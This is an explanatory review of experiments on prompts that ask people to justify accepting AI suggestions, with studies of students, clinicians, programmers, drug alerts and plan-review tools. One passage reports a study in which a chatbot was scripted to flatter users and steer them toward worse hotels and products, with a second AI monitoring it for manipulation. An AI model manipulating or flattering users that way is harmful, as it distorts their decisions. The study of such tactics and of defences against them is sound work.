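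The writing trial met few of the conditions. An instructor would have been a suitable audience, but the survey was anonymous and ungraded, so no instructor could have held a student accountable for a bad reason. Students expected to discuss the exercise in class afterwards, which is a mild form of accountability, but this applied equally to the selection-only group. Students given a box for typing a reason might still have assumed that somebody would read it. That could have had a small effect, but accountability is unlikely to be the main cause of the 24-point fall.

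#### A field test with doctors

Accountability can matter more when a real person will read the explanation. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tried to stop clinicians from prescribing antibiotics for colds, bronchitis and flu, which antibiotics generally don't help. The 18-month trial involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. It didn't involve AI, but it tested asking clinicians for written reasons when their decisions had real consequences.

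All the clinicians first received training on the prescribing guidelines. The researchers then randomly assigned each practice to receive none, one, two or all three of the following:

- **Accountable justification:** clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic had to type a reason, which appeared in the patient's record as an "antibiotic justification note". If they left it blank, the record stated that they had given no justification. They could avoid the note by canceling the prescription.
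- **Suggested alternatives:** the software offered treatments other than antibiotics.
- **Peer comparison:** clinicians received emails comparing their prescribing with that of the colleagues who prescribed inappropriately least often.

The table shows the share of visits for these illnesses that ended with an antibiotic prescription.

| | At the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with control |
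|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | n/a |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

Prescribing fell by 11 points even in the control practices. Accountable justification reduced it by a further 7 points (confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). Peer comparison also had a statistically significant effect, but suggested alternatives did not.

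This is good evidence that a required reason can change what professionals do over many months, but much weaker evidence about why. The clinicians had to think of a reason, but they also knew that colleagues could read it, and the request may have reminded them of the guidelines. Unlike the students, they could also avoid the writing by changing their decision, so the effort of writing is a serious possible explanation. Peer comparison achieved nearly as much with no writing, which suggests that concern about standing among colleagues can be enough.

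The main measure also covered only illnesses for which an antibiotic is usually a mistake, so it can't show whether clinicians got better at telling when one was needed or just prescribed fewer. A study of AI suggestions would have the same limitation if it counted only the flawed ones and ignored the sound ones.

The benefit of asking clinicians for written reasons did not last once the prompts stopped. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that inappropriate prescribing rose in the year after the trial ended, and that only the peer comparison group was still doing better than the controls. If writing reasons had taught clinicians to think differently about antibiotics, some of the improvement should have remained. Explaining could still help at the moment a person has to do it.

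A smaller pilot of the same three interventions, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found that none had a significant effect on prescribing for these illnesses. That prescribing fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2% during the pilot, which left little room for any one intervention to reduce it further. A clinic that introduced written justifications that year without a control group would have credited them with the whole drop.

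### Other limits of the writing trial

Blanket suspicion and the added effort of accepting an answer don't explain the students' decisions well, and accountability probably played a minor part. The remaining explanations are more time, a hint that led students to check better, and self-explanation, quite possibly in combination. Whatever the cause, the trial has other limits that affect how far its result generalizes.

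The high rate of flaws probably matters most. It let Tao and colleagues measure, in one short session, how well people told good suggestions from flawed ones. With ordinary AI output, a person might write reasons for accepting 30 good suggestions before a bad one arrives, and might have stopped thinking about the reasons by then. Eight decisions in one sitting can't show whether that happens.

The students all came from one course whose weekly discussions regularly covered generative AI, so they may have been more likely than most people to find fault with it. They were also judging suggestions about essays they had written a few minutes earlier, which gave them more to compare the suggestions with than a manager has when approving an AI's summary of somebody else's report.

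Models stronger than GPT-4.1 make fewer crude mistakes, and users may find the remaining mistakes harder to catch by asking themselves why they should accept the output. Someone who stops to think will notice an irrelevant data source but may still miss a subtle error in a statistical method.

Nor does the trial show how much better the students' work became, since Tao and colleagues did not assess the revised proposals.

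Because the survey was anonymous, a few students may have answered twice. Their duplicate responses would make the results look slightly more certain than they are, and these students might have seen both versions of the task. Students in the same room could also have glanced at a neighbor's screen. If this made students without the prompt more cautious, the trial would understate the effect. These problems are unlikely to account for a difference of 24 points.

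### A trial that could separate the causes

Tao and colleagues propose adding a group that writes just as much but evaluates nothing. To test the hint too, a trial would need another group that gets a warning but writes nothing. Everyone would still accept or reject each suggestion separately, and the usual selection-only group would be the baseline. The table shows which groups should make fewer mistaken acceptances than the baseline.

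| Group | If time is the cause | If a hint is the cause | If explaining is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, no writing | No | Yes | No |
| Writing that evaluates nothing | Yes | No | No |
| Written reason | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The neutral writing task is hard to design. If students summarize each suggestion, they have to read it closely, which may itself expose a flaw. If they write about something unrelated, such as their journey to class, the task takes time but also distracts them. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that such a condition would be less realistic. Comparing both kinds of neutral writing would show whether attention to the suggestion matters apart from time.

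The warning has to be about as strong as the hint in the justification prompt. Telling students that half of the suggestions are bad would reveal far more than asking them for a reason does. The researchers could ask students in every group afterward how many flawed suggestions they had expected. If the warned students and the students who gave reasons had expected about the same number, the warning would be a fair match for the hint.

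The warning and the extra time can also work together. A warned student may need time to act on the warning, and a student with extra time may not use it unless she suspects something is wrong. A fifth group should therefore get both the warning and the neutral writing. If students who gave reasons still did better than that group, the reasons themselves would have to explain the difference.

The researchers could easily add a test of accountability by telling a random half of the students who give reasons that the instructor will read their reasons with names attached, and telling the other half that the software will delete their reasons unread. To test whether the extra effort of accepting a suggestion matters, they could require some students to give a reason only when they accept one.

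Such a trial would have to be much larger than the one by Tao and colleagues. If neutral writing brought half of the benefit, a fall of 12 points instead of 24, the trial would need about 120 students per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. This is a rough calculation based on estimates from the trial by Tao and colleagues of how much students vary. Five groups would need about 600 students, plus any needed to test accountability or price.

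## Does it matter what the prompt asks?

Students in the writing trial could give any reason, and many of those who accepted flawed suggestions wrote vague reasons or repeated the benefit claimed in the suggestion. A prompt could ask for something more demanding, such as an assumption behind the AI's suggestion, a reason it might be wrong, or an explanation of how a piece of code works. Researchers have tried all of these, but they have rarely counted how often people then accepted flawed AI output.

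### Two questions about an AI's plan

The closest comparison is an online experiment released in January 2026, in which 214 people from the UK and the US reviewed plans and drafts written by GPT-4o. Many AI tools now show users a plan along with the finished work, and a mistake in the plan usually carries over into the result. The researchers hoped that questions about the plan would help people find such mistakes without having to check the whole draft.

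Everyone did the same five writing tasks in the same order and saw the same plans and drafts. Three of the plans had a deliberate flaw, and in each case the draft followed the flawed plan.

| Task | Seeded flaw in the plan |
|---|---|
| Notice about new library services | None |
| Report on user reviews of a productivity app | A step to emphasize the positives, though many reviews were complaints |
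| Essay in favor of importing prescription drugs | None |
| Summary of a council meeting for the mayor | No step for follow-up actions, which the task asked for |
| Factual summary of new research on Anne Frank's death | Extra steps about her resilience and the symbolism of her diary |

After reading the plan and the draft, people rated how ready they were to use. They then answered the questions for their group, rated readiness again and wrote feedback for the AI. There were four groups:

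- **Assumption prompt** (45 people): each step of the plan had a button that opened a question about the assumptions behind that step. People could tick either or both of two ready-made answers, or type their own. They had to do this for at least one step.
- **What-if prompt** (50 people): people chose the most critical step in the plan, then described in a few words what would happen if it failed or changed. They could answer "No impact".
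- **Both prompts** (59 people): people answered the assumption prompt and then the what-if prompt.
- **No prompt** (60 people): people clicked "Proceed".

A person could therefore get past the assumption prompt by ticking a box about the easiest step, without writing anything, though on average people answered for several steps per task. The what-if prompt required some typing, which made it more like a justification prompt, but neither prompt asked people why they were accepting or rejecting the draft.

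### Clues in the ready-made answers

The assumption prompt also gave people information that the what-if prompt did not. In the app task, the flawed step was to emphasize the positives. One of the ready-made assumptions for that step was that a balanced view of positives and negatives is more persuasive, which nearly states the flaw. In the council task, the plan left out follow-up actions, and a ready-made answer for its last step was "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness". Anyone who opened that question and remembered the task had a strong clue about what was missing.

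The what-if questions followed one template for every task and contained no such clues. If the assumption prompt worked better, the reason could be the question, the clues or both. GPT-4o helped write the ready-made answers, so a commercial tool could produce similar ones. But they might not give such clear clues to mistakes that weren't planted on purpose.

The what-if prompt was also badly suited to finding these flaws. People can't choose a missing step as the most critical one, and few would choose a superfluous one. Someone who imagines a sound step failing will mostly learn why that step is useful, which is a reason to think well of the plan.

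### Which prompt led to fewer mistakes?

The researchers compared each person's written feedback with the list of seeded flaws. They also counted mistaken acceptances on the three flawed tasks and mistaken rejections on the two sound ones.

Mistaken acceptances were least common with the assumption prompt and most common with the what-if prompt. The difference was statistically significant (chi-square 10.25, *p* = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). The effect size, Cramér's V, was 0.19 on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). If the two groups were similar in size, their rates of mistaken acceptance differed by at most about 19 percentage points.

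The result is less certain than the *p*-value suggests. The figures imply that the test treated 285 judgments as independent. But 95 people made three judgments each, and a careless person will probably miss more than one flaw.

No other difference in mistaken acceptance was significant, including the differences between each prompt and no prompt. The experiment therefore suggests that one question can work better than another, but these results don't show that either works better than asking nothing. The claim in the paper's abstract that the assumption prompt reduces overreliance is too strong.

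The planning experiment could still have missed a real benefit, since by a rough calculation, groups of this size would be too small to detect a 10-point improvement over no prompt more often than not. Also, even people without a prompt had to write feedback on the draft and could earn a bonus for good feedback, whereas those without a prompt in the writing trial only had to click. An extra question may add little when people already have to write down their criticisms.

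There was no sign that the prompts made people more suspicious of correct AI output. Mistaken rejections were most common with no prompt and least common with the assumption prompt, although none of these differences was significant.

The drafts may also have contained mistakes that the researchers did not plant. According to the council summary, for example, Councilmember Richardson introduced the motion and the vote was unanimous, but the meeting transcript supports neither claim. A careful reader could object to those claims and still miss the flaw the researchers had planted, which was the omission of follow-up actions.

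### Did people know which prompt helped them?

People who answered both prompts gave higher helpfulness ratings than people who answered either one alone, and the ratings of the two single prompts did not differ significantly. These ratings don't support the abstract's statement that people found the what-if prompt the most helpful.

The researchers also interviewed 12 other people, who tried the assumption prompt, the what-if prompt and no prompt. Six liked the assumption prompt best and four preferred the what-if prompt. One who preferred the assumption prompt had skimmed the app report and didn't know how to start checking it. The prompt led this person back to a particular step of the plan, where they noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information that wasn't in the task.

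The people who answered both prompts gave the highest helpfulness ratings, but their rate of mistaken acceptance was not significantly lower than any other group's. A designer who relied on users' helpfulness ratings to choose a prompt could easily choose the wrong one.

### An analysis that points the other way

The paper also contains a regression that seems to contradict its main finding. It predicts whether a person's feedback was accurate, meaning they noticed the flaw in a flawed draft or found none in a sound one. Like the main model in the writing trial, it accounts for people giving several answers each.

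In this regression, people with the assumption prompt had much lower odds of giving accurate feedback than people with no prompt (odds ratio 0.45, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75). This conflicts with the raw data, in which the assumption group was the most accurate of the four groups.

| Group | Rank for accuracy in the raw data | Accuracy in the regression | Accuracy if the outcome was reversed |
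|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption prompt | 1st | 33% | 67% |
| Both prompts | 2nd | 42% | 58% |
| No prompt | 3rd | 52% | 48% |
| What-if prompt | 4th | 58% | 42% |

The regression ranks the four groups in exactly the opposite order from the raw data. It also reverses the task results. In the raw data, people were less accurate on the three flawed drafts than on the two sound ones, but in the regression they were more accurate on the flawed drafts. Adjusting for people's traits should not reverse the task results, because everyone did all five tasks.

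The most likely explanation is that the outcome was coded backwards in the regression, with 1 for inaccurate feedback and 0 for accurate feedback. In the appendix, the researchers define 1 as a correct answer, but they interpret the assumption group's low figure to mean that the prompt made mistakes less likely, which makes sense only if 1 stood for a mistake. This explanation is an inference, because the researchers describe the regression as consistent with the raw results and do not mention a reversal.

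The results for personality traits don't settle whether the outcome is reversed. The regression links actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views, with less accurate feedback. Reversing the outcome would link it with more accurate feedback, which is more plausible. But it would also link need for cognition with slightly less accurate feedback, which is hard to believe, although that result was not significant.

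If the outcome was reversed, the odds ratio for accurate feedback is 1/0.45, or about 2.2, in favor of the assumption prompt. With a *p*-value of 0.002, that would be the experiment's best evidence that a prompt works better than no prompt.

But the appendix also gives a *p*-value of 0.33 for the same comparison, after a correction for comparing several groups. Four groups allow six comparisons, and even the strict Bonferroni correction would raise 0.002 only to 0.012, so at least one of the *p*-values seems to be wrong. Until someone corrects or reruns the analysis, the regression is not good evidence that the assumption prompt helped or harmed people compared with no prompt.

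### Asking for a reason against

A justification prompt asks people to support a decision, which may encourage them to look only for evidence in its favor. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested this idea in *Reasons for Confidence*. They gave people general knowledge questions with two possible answers and asked how likely their chosen answer was to be correct. People are often overconfident on such questions. For example, they may be right on far fewer than 90% of the answers they feel 90% sure about.

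In the first experiment, people listed reasons for and against both answers before choosing one. Their confidence then matched their accuracy much better. In the second, people chose an answer first and then wrote a reason supporting it, a reason against it, or one of each. Only writing reasons against the chosen answer improved the match between confidence and accuracy. Writing a supporting reason alone did not help, presumably because people had already thought of one when they chose.

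This seems to conflict with the writing trial, in which students mostly defended their own decisions and still accepted far fewer flawed suggestions. Timing may explain the difference, because people in the second experiment had already chosen, whereas students could still reject a suggestion if they couldn't think of a good reason to accept it. The studies also measured different outcomes, since Koriat and colleagues measured how sure people were of their own answers, not whether they accepted anyone else's.

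Direct evidence on asking AI users for a reason the AI might be wrong is hard to find. The paper on the planning experiment cites *To Trust or to Think* as finding that it helps to make people consider why an AI's recommendation might be wrong. But *To Trust or to Think* tested no designs that asked people for a reason of any kind.

Asking only for objections could also make people reject more suggestions without getting better at telling good from bad. People can find something wrong with almost any suggestion, as the students did when they called flawed ones "not necessary", and they might raise equally weak objections to sound ones. Asking for the best reason on each side, as in the first experiment by Koriat and colleagues, should reduce that risk but would take more writing.

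### Letting the AI ask the questions

An AI can also prompt doubt by asking a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether the reasoning in statements about divisive social issues was logically valid. One group got an AI's explanation of what was right or wrong with the reasoning. A second group got the same kind of information as a question and had to draw the conclusion themselves. A third group got no help.

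People who got questions were better at recognizing flawed reasoning than people who got explanations or nothing. However, the AI was always correct, so the experiment could not measure mistaken acceptance of its output. It shows that a pointed question can help someone find a flaw that the system has already identified. The clues in the assumption prompt may have worked in the same way. An AI can't be relied on to generate such questions about its own undetected mistakes.

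A tool can also show more general challenges next to an AI's suggestions. In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) built a tool that suggests criteria for shortlisting items from a dataset. One version showed AI-written "provocations" alongside the criteria. The study compared versions to test the effect on critical thinking, not on how many flawed suggestions people accepted. People can also read a provocation without answering it, as they can with a warning label.

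Singh, Guan and Rieh (2025), in *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts*, studied 40 university students searching for information with an AI tool. Metacognitive prompts ask people to think about their own thinking, for example by checking how well they understand something or whether they have overlooked a point of view. Students who saw these prompts explored more topics, asked more follow-up questions, and said the prompts helped them evaluate the AI's answers.

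The study measured how students searched and what they thought of the prompts, but not whether they believed fewer false answers. More searching might expose an error if it leads students to an independent source. But if they ask the same AI every follow-up question, they might only collect more detail about something untrue.

### Explaining code before using it

In programming, a stricter version of the justification prompt requires people to explain AI-written code before they can add it to their project. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested such a requirement, called an Explanation Gate, with 78 novice programmers who knew some JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the software framework they had to use.

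Participants had 90 minutes to build a web application that let students choose courses and avoid timetable clashes. One group worked without AI. The other two had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to write code for them. In one of these, a window blocked each substantial piece of AI code and displayed this prompt: "Explain the causal logic of this block. How does it handle state updates?" An application's state is the information it currently holds, such as the courses a student has chosen.

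A second AI model, GPT-4o, scored each explanation from 1 to 5. To get a 3, the person had to explain why the code worked, including how its parts affected one another. A lower score kept the code blocked, and the person received guiding questions from GPT-4o that didn't give the answer away.

After the building phase, everyone lost access to AI, and the experimenters put a bug into each person's application. They removed the instruction to wait for the database to respond, along with the code that undid a change on screen if saving failed. As a result, a chosen course could appear on the screen but vanish when the page reloaded. People had 30 minutes to find and fix the bug.

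| Group | Average score of the application | Fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65% | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| AI, no explanation required | 92% | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| AI, explanation required | 89% | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The two groups that used AI built applications of similar quality, but people who had to explain the code were 38 percentage points more likely to repair it later. With only 26 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 63 points.

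This measures learning. The experimenters added the bug after people had accepted the code, so the result doesn't show whether the gate would have stopped anyone from accepting faulty code. Someone who understands a program is presumably more likely to notice a bad addition to it, but a person can also accurately explain code that does the wrong thing.

#### The question pointed at the bug

The gate asked how the code handled state updates, and the bug was in a state update. Among people in that group who fixed it, 64% said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. One participant said the window had made them "realize I didn't actually know why the state was updating". Self-explanation is meant to expose such gaps, but the question also pointed people to the part of the program that later broke. The benefit might have been smaller for a bug in the search box or the timetable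 check.

Sankaranarayanan attributes the difference mainly to the explanations but acknowledges that the interruption itself may have contributed. People with the gate also spent about 16 minutes longer building their applications, so this experiment, like the writing trial, can't separate the effect of explaining from the effect of extra time.

#### The gate rejected weak answers

Unlike the prompt in the writing trial, the gate also refused bad explanations. People submitted 412 explanations over 172 encounters with the gate. If every encounter ended in a pass, the AI judge rejected 240 explanations, or 58%. In 62% of the rejected explanations, people repeated their request to the AI or the names in the code without explaining how anything worked.

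These resemble the vague and echoed reasons in the writing trial, where nothing stopped a student from submitting them. With the gate, people most often passed on the second attempt, after one round of guiding questions. Checking the answers may therefore matter as much as choosing the question. Testing this would require another group that saw the same question but could type anything and continue.

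*ExplainRoute* (Gai, Zhang and Huang, 2026) gives weak evidence that the follow-up to a person's explanation matters. In the study, AI tutors responded to people's explanations of single lines of code, either by asking for another explanation in the person's own words or by asking a narrower question about what was probably missing. Another AI model rated the two kinds of response almost equally, at 4.60 and 4.66 out of 5, but gave only 2.82 to responses from a tutor that had not seen the person's explanation. No learners used the tutors, so these ratings don't show whether people would understand the code better or reject wrong code more often.

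#### Other ways to make people engage with code

Some novice programmers ask how AI code works even when they don't have to explain it. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, the six people with unrestricted access to AI who fixed the bug had asked the AI an average of 4.2 questions about how its code worked. The 20 who failed had asked an average of 0.4. Asking may have helped the six, or they may have been more curious and capable to begin with.

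Explaining finished code may also be less effective than working out the steps before seeing it. A 2025 study compared several techniques for novice programmers, including explaining AI code before using it. The most effective one took learners through the problem step by step, asking what had to happen at each stage before showing them the code for it. This is closer to making people answer before they see the AI's advice. Like the gate experiment, the study tested what people could do later without AI, not how much faulty code they accepted.

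### A general reason, a reason against or a specific check?

The evidence for these questions is uneven because most of the experiments did not measure mistaken acceptance. The table shows each kind of question applied to an AI suggestion that cites an invented theory.

| What the prompt asks for | Example | Evidence on mistaken acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| A reason for the decision | Why are you accepting or rejecting this? | Fell from 65% to 41% in the writing trial |
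| A reason against | What is the best reason not to accept this? | Not measured; Koriat and colleagues measured confidence |
| An assumption | What does this suggestion take for granted? | Lower than with a what-if question, but not clearly lower than with no prompt |
| How it works | How does this theory lead to your hypothesis? | Not measured; Sankaranarayanan measured later repair of code |
| A specific check | Where did you find the article it cites? | Not measured separately |

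Of these prompts, only a request for a reason has good evidence that it reduces mistaken acceptances compared with asking for a decision alone. The planning experiment doesn't justify replacing it with a question about assumptions, because the experiment's best result depended on a weak alternative and on ready-made answers that contained clues.

A specific check should work better when the likely mistake is known in advance. Few students in the writing trial questioned whether the invented theory or its references were real. Asking each student where they found the cited article would have forced them to look for it. This check should also cause fewer mistaken rejections than a request for objections, because a sound suggestion has real references and would usually pass.

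However, a specific check catches only the mistake it targets. Suppose the students without a justification prompt had accepted each of the four flaws 65% of the time. If a citation check then stopped them all from accepting the invented theory but didn't affect the other three flaws, overall acceptance would fall to about 49%, still higher than the 41% among students who had to give a reason of their choice. A general question is less likely to expose any particular flaw, but it gives people a chance to notice flaws that the designer didn't foresee.

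A tool could combine the two kinds of prompt by asking for a reason in most cases and adding a specific check when a suggestion contains something that often goes wrong, such as a citation or a calculation. Asking every question every time would probably be unwise. In the planning experiment, people who answered both prompts did no better in the raw data than people who answered only the assumption prompt, and they found the questions more mentally demanding.

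## When do justification prompts fail or push people the wrong way?

Tao and colleagues tested their prompt in fairly favorable conditions. Students had to justify their choice whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, and they only had to do it eight times. A company that added the same prompt to its software might require reasons for only one of those choices, hundreds of times a week, from people who already trust the AI.

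Earlier experiments showed some kinds of failure. A student who has never studied learning theory may not realize that a theory is made up, professional pilots flew no better when experimenters made them accountable, and answering two questions about an AI's plan worked no better than answering one. The table lists five other kinds, but very little of the evidence on them comes from people writing reasons about AI output.

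| What goes wrong | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| The user has a motive or habit that the prompt leaves alone | Other cognitive forcing functions, and one experiment with written replies |
| Only one of the two choices needs a reason | Analogy with hospital drug alerts |
| The reason defends a choice the user has already made | Written reasons, mostly about things other than AI advice |
| The prompt becomes routine | Analogy with hospital alerts and security warnings |
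| An AI writes the reason | Inference from the writing trial |

### When the user is inclined to follow the AI anyway

A prompt can make people stop, but what they do next depends on their goals and habits. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three cognitive forcing designs with 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with help from a biased AI. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the designs reduced the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. *To Trust or to Think* likewise concluded, on weak evidence, that cognitive forcing mostly helps people who enjoy thinking. A study of 373 people could also have missed a modest benefit.

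An earlier experiment on the same kind of decision suggests why a pause might not help. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), people read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. They chose whether to send medical help or the police, with instructions to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described him as white or Black, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. Biased AI recommendations swayed both clinicians and non-experts, but flags that described a risk without recommending an action did not.

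In this task, each recommendation can look reasonable on its own. Calling the police on an agitated man may be defensible, and the bias shows only in the AI recommending it more often for Black or Muslim men than for others in the same state. Someone who had to give a reason could truthfully write "he sounds agitated" and never notice the pattern. The seeded flaws in the writing trial were much easier to catch because each was visible in the suggestion itself.

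#### Answering first, then giving in

Cognitive forcing seemed to backfire in a small experiment at Hanoi Open University. In 2026, Nguyen and Do gave 151 Vietnamese economics students one multiple-choice question about an English passage. All the students saw an AI response that recommended the same wrong option, with a misleading explanation.

Some students saw the response immediately, in either a confident or a hesitant tone. Others had to answer the question themselves before seeing the confident version, and could then change their answer. Some students in this second group also received guidance that pointed towards the correct option before their first answer.

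| Group | Students | Correct before seeing the AI's answer | Correct at the end | Chose the AI's wrong option at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident AI | 49 | n/a | 45% | 35% |
| Hesitant AI | 30 | n/a | 30% | 40% |
| Answer first | 42 | 36% | 21% | 64% |
| Answer first, with guidance | 30 | 47% | 20% | 53% |

The hesitant tone did not help, and students who answered first did worse than those who saw the confident response right away. Nguyen and Do used one-sided tests that could detect only an improvement. A two-sided test on the same figures gives *p*-values of about 0.02 for both answer-first groups, so chance is not a very good explanation for their worse results.

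Oddly, students who saw the confident response from the start did about as well as the others did before seeing any AI response, so the bad advice seems to have barely affected them. The harm to the other students may have come from being asked the same question twice. A student who gives an answer, sees a different one and then gets the question again could easily conclude that the first answer was wrong. The answer-first design in *To Trust or to Think* did not have this effect.

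The study is too weak to settle much. It used a single question, and no student wrote a reason. Students were told to pick their group by clicking the top item in a shuffled list, so assignment was random only if they all did. The AI was always wrong, so the study couldn't measure mistaken rejections.

#### A warning with and without a written reply

Poonsiriwong and colleagues did require writing. They asked 150 Americans to use a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten points in these conversations, the chatbot used a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or one-sided praise for a product, and the person then had to make a choice. In one case, it described a hotel warmly even though a nearby one was cheaper and better rated.

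Some people first read a briefing on these tactics, and some of those also wrote an example of one. For others, a second AI system monitored the conversation. When it detected a tactic, a cartoon dog barked and a warning appeared with the name of the suspected tactic and a question to think about. Half of the people who got these warnings could dismiss them, while the other half had to type a reply before continuing.

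| Group (30 people each) | Followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, and writing an example | 59.3% |
| Warning, dismissable | 53.7% |
| Warning, written reply required | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning did significantly better than no help, although the researchers had predicted that the warning with a required reply would work best. Half of the people without help chose the overpriced hotel, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissible warning.

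This is close to one of the comparisons needed to separate the effect of writing from the effect of a hint, because both groups got the same kind of warning and only one had to write. Writing added no detectable benefit. But by a rough calculation from the reported averages, the written reply could be anywhere from slightly better to about 20 percentage points worse than the dismissable warning. Compared with no help, it could have anywhere from no effect to an 18-point benefit.

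The required reply also differed from a justification prompt in that people answered a question about the conversation and didn't have to defend the choice they made afterwards. They could type anything, and they had to reply often. Based on the reported figures for detections and false alarms, the dog barked about 13 times per person in 28 chatbot messages, and roughly three in ten of those barks came where the script contained no manipulation. Typing a reply each time might well have been irritating enough to cancel out any benefit.

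People who trusted AI more followed more of the manipulative recommendations, although the correlation was modest (0.22) and the researchers measured trust only after the conversations. Flattery produced the highest compliance of any tactic, at 77%, but people flagged it as manipulative only 4% of the time. Flattery gives people a motive to agree, and asking them to reflect doesn't remove it.

The experiment counted only manipulative recommendations. It therefore can't show whether either warning also made people turn down good advice.

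### When only one choice needs a reason

Writing a reason takes effort, so requiring it for one choice makes the other cheaper. Suppose a user thinks there is a probability *p* that some AI output is flawed. Either kind of mistake costs the user *L*, and writing a reason costs *k*. If only rejections need a reason, rejecting is worthwhile when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*L* + *k*, which means *p* > ½ + *k*/(2*L*).

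The left side of the first inequality is the expected loss from accepting flawed output. The right side is the expected loss from rejecting sound output, plus *k*, the effort of writing a reason. If only acceptances need a reason, the plus sign in the second inequality becomes a minus. If acceptances and rejections both need one, *k* appears on both sides and cancels.

If writing a reason is a fifth as costly to the user as a mistake, the thresholds are:

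| A reason is necessary for | The user rejects output if the chance of a flaw is above |
|---|---|
| Both choices, or neither | 50% |
| Rejecting only | 60% |
| Accepting only | 40% |

In this model, requiring a reason for only one choice changes how readily people accept output but doesn't make them better at telling good from bad. The effect is strongest for people who care least about mistakes. If writing a reason for rejecting bothers someone as much as a mistake would, they would have to be more than 100% sure the output is wrong to prefer rejecting it, so they accept everything. The model leaves out any benefit from thinking while writing, which could outweigh the bias.

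#### Drug alerts

Hospitals have used one-sided justification requirements for years. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs, and often asks for a reason if they override the warning. A doctor who follows the warning and cancels the prescription usually doesn't have to explain why. The alerts come from programmed rules, so they are only an analogy for AI suggestions.

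Doctors override most alerts, though the asymmetry alone would lead them to obey too many. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) report that doctors at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95.2% of about 4.4 million alerts over two and a half years.

Many of those alerts were reasonable to override. Four in five warned of duplicate drugs, and a doctor could set off several by combining tablets of different strengths to make up one dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Two pharmacists reviewed a sample of 307 overrides and considered 79% appropriate. For warnings about newly recorded drug allergies, though, they considered only 16 of 37 overrides appropriate. The sample deliberately included rarer kinds of alert, so the 79% doesn't apply to all 4.2 million overrides.

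In the model's terms, *k* was tiny at these hospitals because doctors picked a reason from a menu, and one option was that they had selected no reason. But obeying a false alarm could leave a patient without a necessary drug.

Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan made drug interaction alerts much harder to override. For the most serious drug combinations, a doctor had to contact a pharmacist for a password that changed every day, then enter it with a reason. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, counted 170 distinct alerts in a year. Doctors canceled the prescription in 35% of these cases, compared with the roughly 5% of alerts that Saudi doctors did not override.

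The password may have made the difference, but the Japanese alerts were also rarer and more serious, and the pharmacist could tell the doctor something useful. Neither hospital had a comparison group without the requirement. The combination that doctors canceled most often does fit the model. It was an anti-diarrhea drug with an iron supplement, which the researchers describe as low-risk, so perhaps it was not worth a phone call. For a combination of cholesterol drugs, doctors got the password 35 times and gave up only eight times.

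#### Judges and risk scores

A court would create the same asymmetry if it required judges to write a reason only when they departed from an algorithm's risk score. Following the score would be quicker and would leave no written explanation for anyone to criticize.

Whether that does harm depends on how good the departures are. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that letting officials override algorithms mostly fails to improve outcomes. If so, discouraging overrides might not make the average decision worse. But the judge is there to catch the cases that the score gets wrong, and the rule would deter good departures as much as bad ones, since both need the same paperwork.

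*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organizations require a documented reason for agreeing with a system as well as for disagreeing, and check a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. This advice follows from the model but is not the result of an experiment.

#### Making acceptance the harder choice

Requiring a reason only for accepting AI output should prevent some mistaken acceptances, but it may also lead people to reject sound output. Other ways of making AI advice harder to use can have the same effect. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje (2026) found that delaying the AI's advice and showing it only some of the time reduced overreliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often.

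Requiring a reason for only one choice may still be right when that choice is nearly always a mistake, as in the antibiotic trial, where only prescribing needed a reason. There was also little risk of people rejecting sound output in the programming experiment, where having to explain AI-written code barely affected the quality of the applications. But people there were short of time, and writing all the code themselves would have taken far more effort than explaining the AI's version.

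### When the reason defends a choice already made

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. On this view, people usually reach a conclusion by intuition and then look for arguments to support it. They put little effort into criticizing their own arguments but are fairly demanding about other people's.

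Under the theory, users may judge an AI suggestion well because it is someone else's argument. But once they click "accept", it becomes their own position, and having to explain why encourages them to defend it. This could leave them more attached to a bad suggestion than if they hadn't been asked.

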